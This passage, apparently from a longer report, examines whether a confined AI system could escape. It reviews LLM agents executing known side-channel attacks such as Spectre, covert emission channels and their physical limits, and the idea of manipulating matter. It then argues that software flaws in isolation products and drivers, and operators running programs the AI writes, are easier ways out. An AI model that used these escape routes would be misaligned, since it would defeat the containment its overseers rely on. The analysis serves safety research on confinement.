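Without the documents, the agent never succeeded, even with the measuring tools. It made small errors in order and timing that ruined the attack, then often attributed the failure to the processor's defences or to noise. The team's system wrote the documents by comparing the models' failed attempts with working attacks, so they gave the models expert knowledge that a confined system might not have. With only ten runs per set-up, the difference between five successes and seven could easily be chance, but the difference between none and seven is much less likely to be.

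In later tests, success rates reached 100% for Claude Sonnet 4 on one type of Spectre attack and 80% for Qwen3-Coder on another kind of timing attack. Dipta and colleagues report producing one working attack in less than four minutes for $1.25. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may need less help. The experiment did not test whether the models could find a new flaw.

Other researchers have used AI to search for flaws in chip designs. The agents in *Mjolnir* (2026) look for vulnerabilities in security chips by reading their design code and firmware, then confirm them with tests in each project's own simulated environment. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) cites a tool that identified weaknesses in design code with 89% precision, so about one alarm in nine was false. Precision does not measure how many weaknesses the tool missed. According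 to the review, current systems are also poor at interpreting how several chips in one package work together.

Reading a memory chip's design code would not reveal Rowhammer, because the chip's logic can be correct even when its cells disturb each other. Being good at reading designs is therefore only weak evidence of being good at finding new physical effects.

There is a little evidence about language models using physical measurements. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes a 2023 system called AgentSCA, in which a language model read a description of some hardware, wrote measurement scripts and improved them using the results. The survey concludes that such agents reduce the expertise and cost that side-channel attacks require. These reductions would help a human attacker with a laboratory more than an AI system without instruments.

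Together, these results make it plausible that an AI system could use a known hardware flaw if it had good documents and could test its attempts on the machine. They do not show an AI discovering a physical effect that people had missed.

### What more intelligence could add

Small teams with modest budgets found these channels, so they probably missed some. Rowhammer was not published until 2014, although the vulnerable memory was already in ordinary computers. Better methods have also produced very large gains on the same hardware, as GPUThor did over GPUHammer. An AI more capable than these researchers might make several such improvements at once.

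BitJabber's speed came mostly from a better receiver. A confined AI can choose what its computer transmits but cannot improve the equipment or software outside, so it may have to send more slowly.

Signal strength is also limited, and under the Shannon–Hartley formula, strengthening a signal already well above the noise adds little capacity. If the signal is far weaker than the noise, making it ten times stronger gives almost ten times the capacity, so clever ways of strengthening a signal help most, proportionally, on the worst channels. Ten times the power gives a radio signal in open air about three times the range, but it extends the range of a slow magnetic field by less than half, because that signal's power falls with the sixth power of the distance.

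These limits apply to any sender, however intelligent. They cap the data rate of a known channel once its power, noise and bandwidth are known, but they cannot rule out a channel that nobody has thought of. Even an unknown channel would have to draw its energy from the machine, and the receiver would have to distinguish its signal from noise. MIRI (2014) cited covert channels as a precedent for studying a safety problem decades in advance. Half a century of work has produced a long list of these channels, though most are new ways of making the same few kinds of signal.

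### Precise manipulation of matter

Babcock and colleagues mention speculation that an AI might go beyond sending messages and choose computations that trigger "unknown corner cases in physics". None of the demonstrations described here suggests anything like this, and known physics explains all of them at least in outline.

No demonstration has come close to manipulating matter precisely outside the machine. Rowhammer is the most precise effect, because it can change a single bit. But it moves only electric charge, perhaps tens of thousands of electrons, and cannot move or assemble atoms. It also works only on memory cells that happen to be weak, in positions the manufacturer fixed.

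A computer's emissions are far too coarse to manipulate individual atoms. At a distance, a radio wave cannot be focused on a spot much smaller than half its wavelength. At 1 GHz, that is 15 centimetres, hundreds of millions of times the width of an atom. Fields close to a chip's wires vary over much shorter distances, but they fade over similarly short ones. Heat and sound from a computer also spread out in an uncontrolled way.

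The larger physical effects either were crude, as when Chen and Oswald destroyed processors, or relied on other equipment, as when Stuxnet damaged centrifuges. An AI system would likewise need machines or people to build or move something.

### Easier ways out

Babcock and colleagues write that turning hardware into a radio "may seem unlikely", and they consider ordinary software flaws a more pressing concern. They looked up the main products for isolating programs in a public database of security flaws, and every one they checked had had a critical vulnerability in the previous two years. They also singled out graphics drivers, which are very complicated and need low-level access to the hardware. GPUBreach later supported this concern, since it needed ordinary programming errors in NVIDIA's driver to get from the graphics card to the host.

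Babcock and colleagues list homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data that stays encrypted throughout, as one option for stronger confinement. The computer performs the same sequence of steps whatever the encrypted values are, so a system run this way could not vary the workload to send a signal. It would also run far more slowly. Babcock and colleagues expect researchers in a competitive field to reject such measures and accept only those that keep costs within the same order of magnitude.

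Several forum critics objected that nobody would build an AI and seal it off completely, since the operators want something from it. One wrote that a lead box at the bottom of the ocean would probably hold an AI, and that the hard problem is containing it while getting useful work out of it. The approved output is usually a much better channel than anything the hardware provides. A 500-word answer contains about 24,000 bits. ODINI would take almost seven hours to send that much over a metre, and BitWhisper would take four months. If the answer includes a program and an operator runs it on a connected computer, the operator has carried it across the air gap, just as employees carried infected USB drives.
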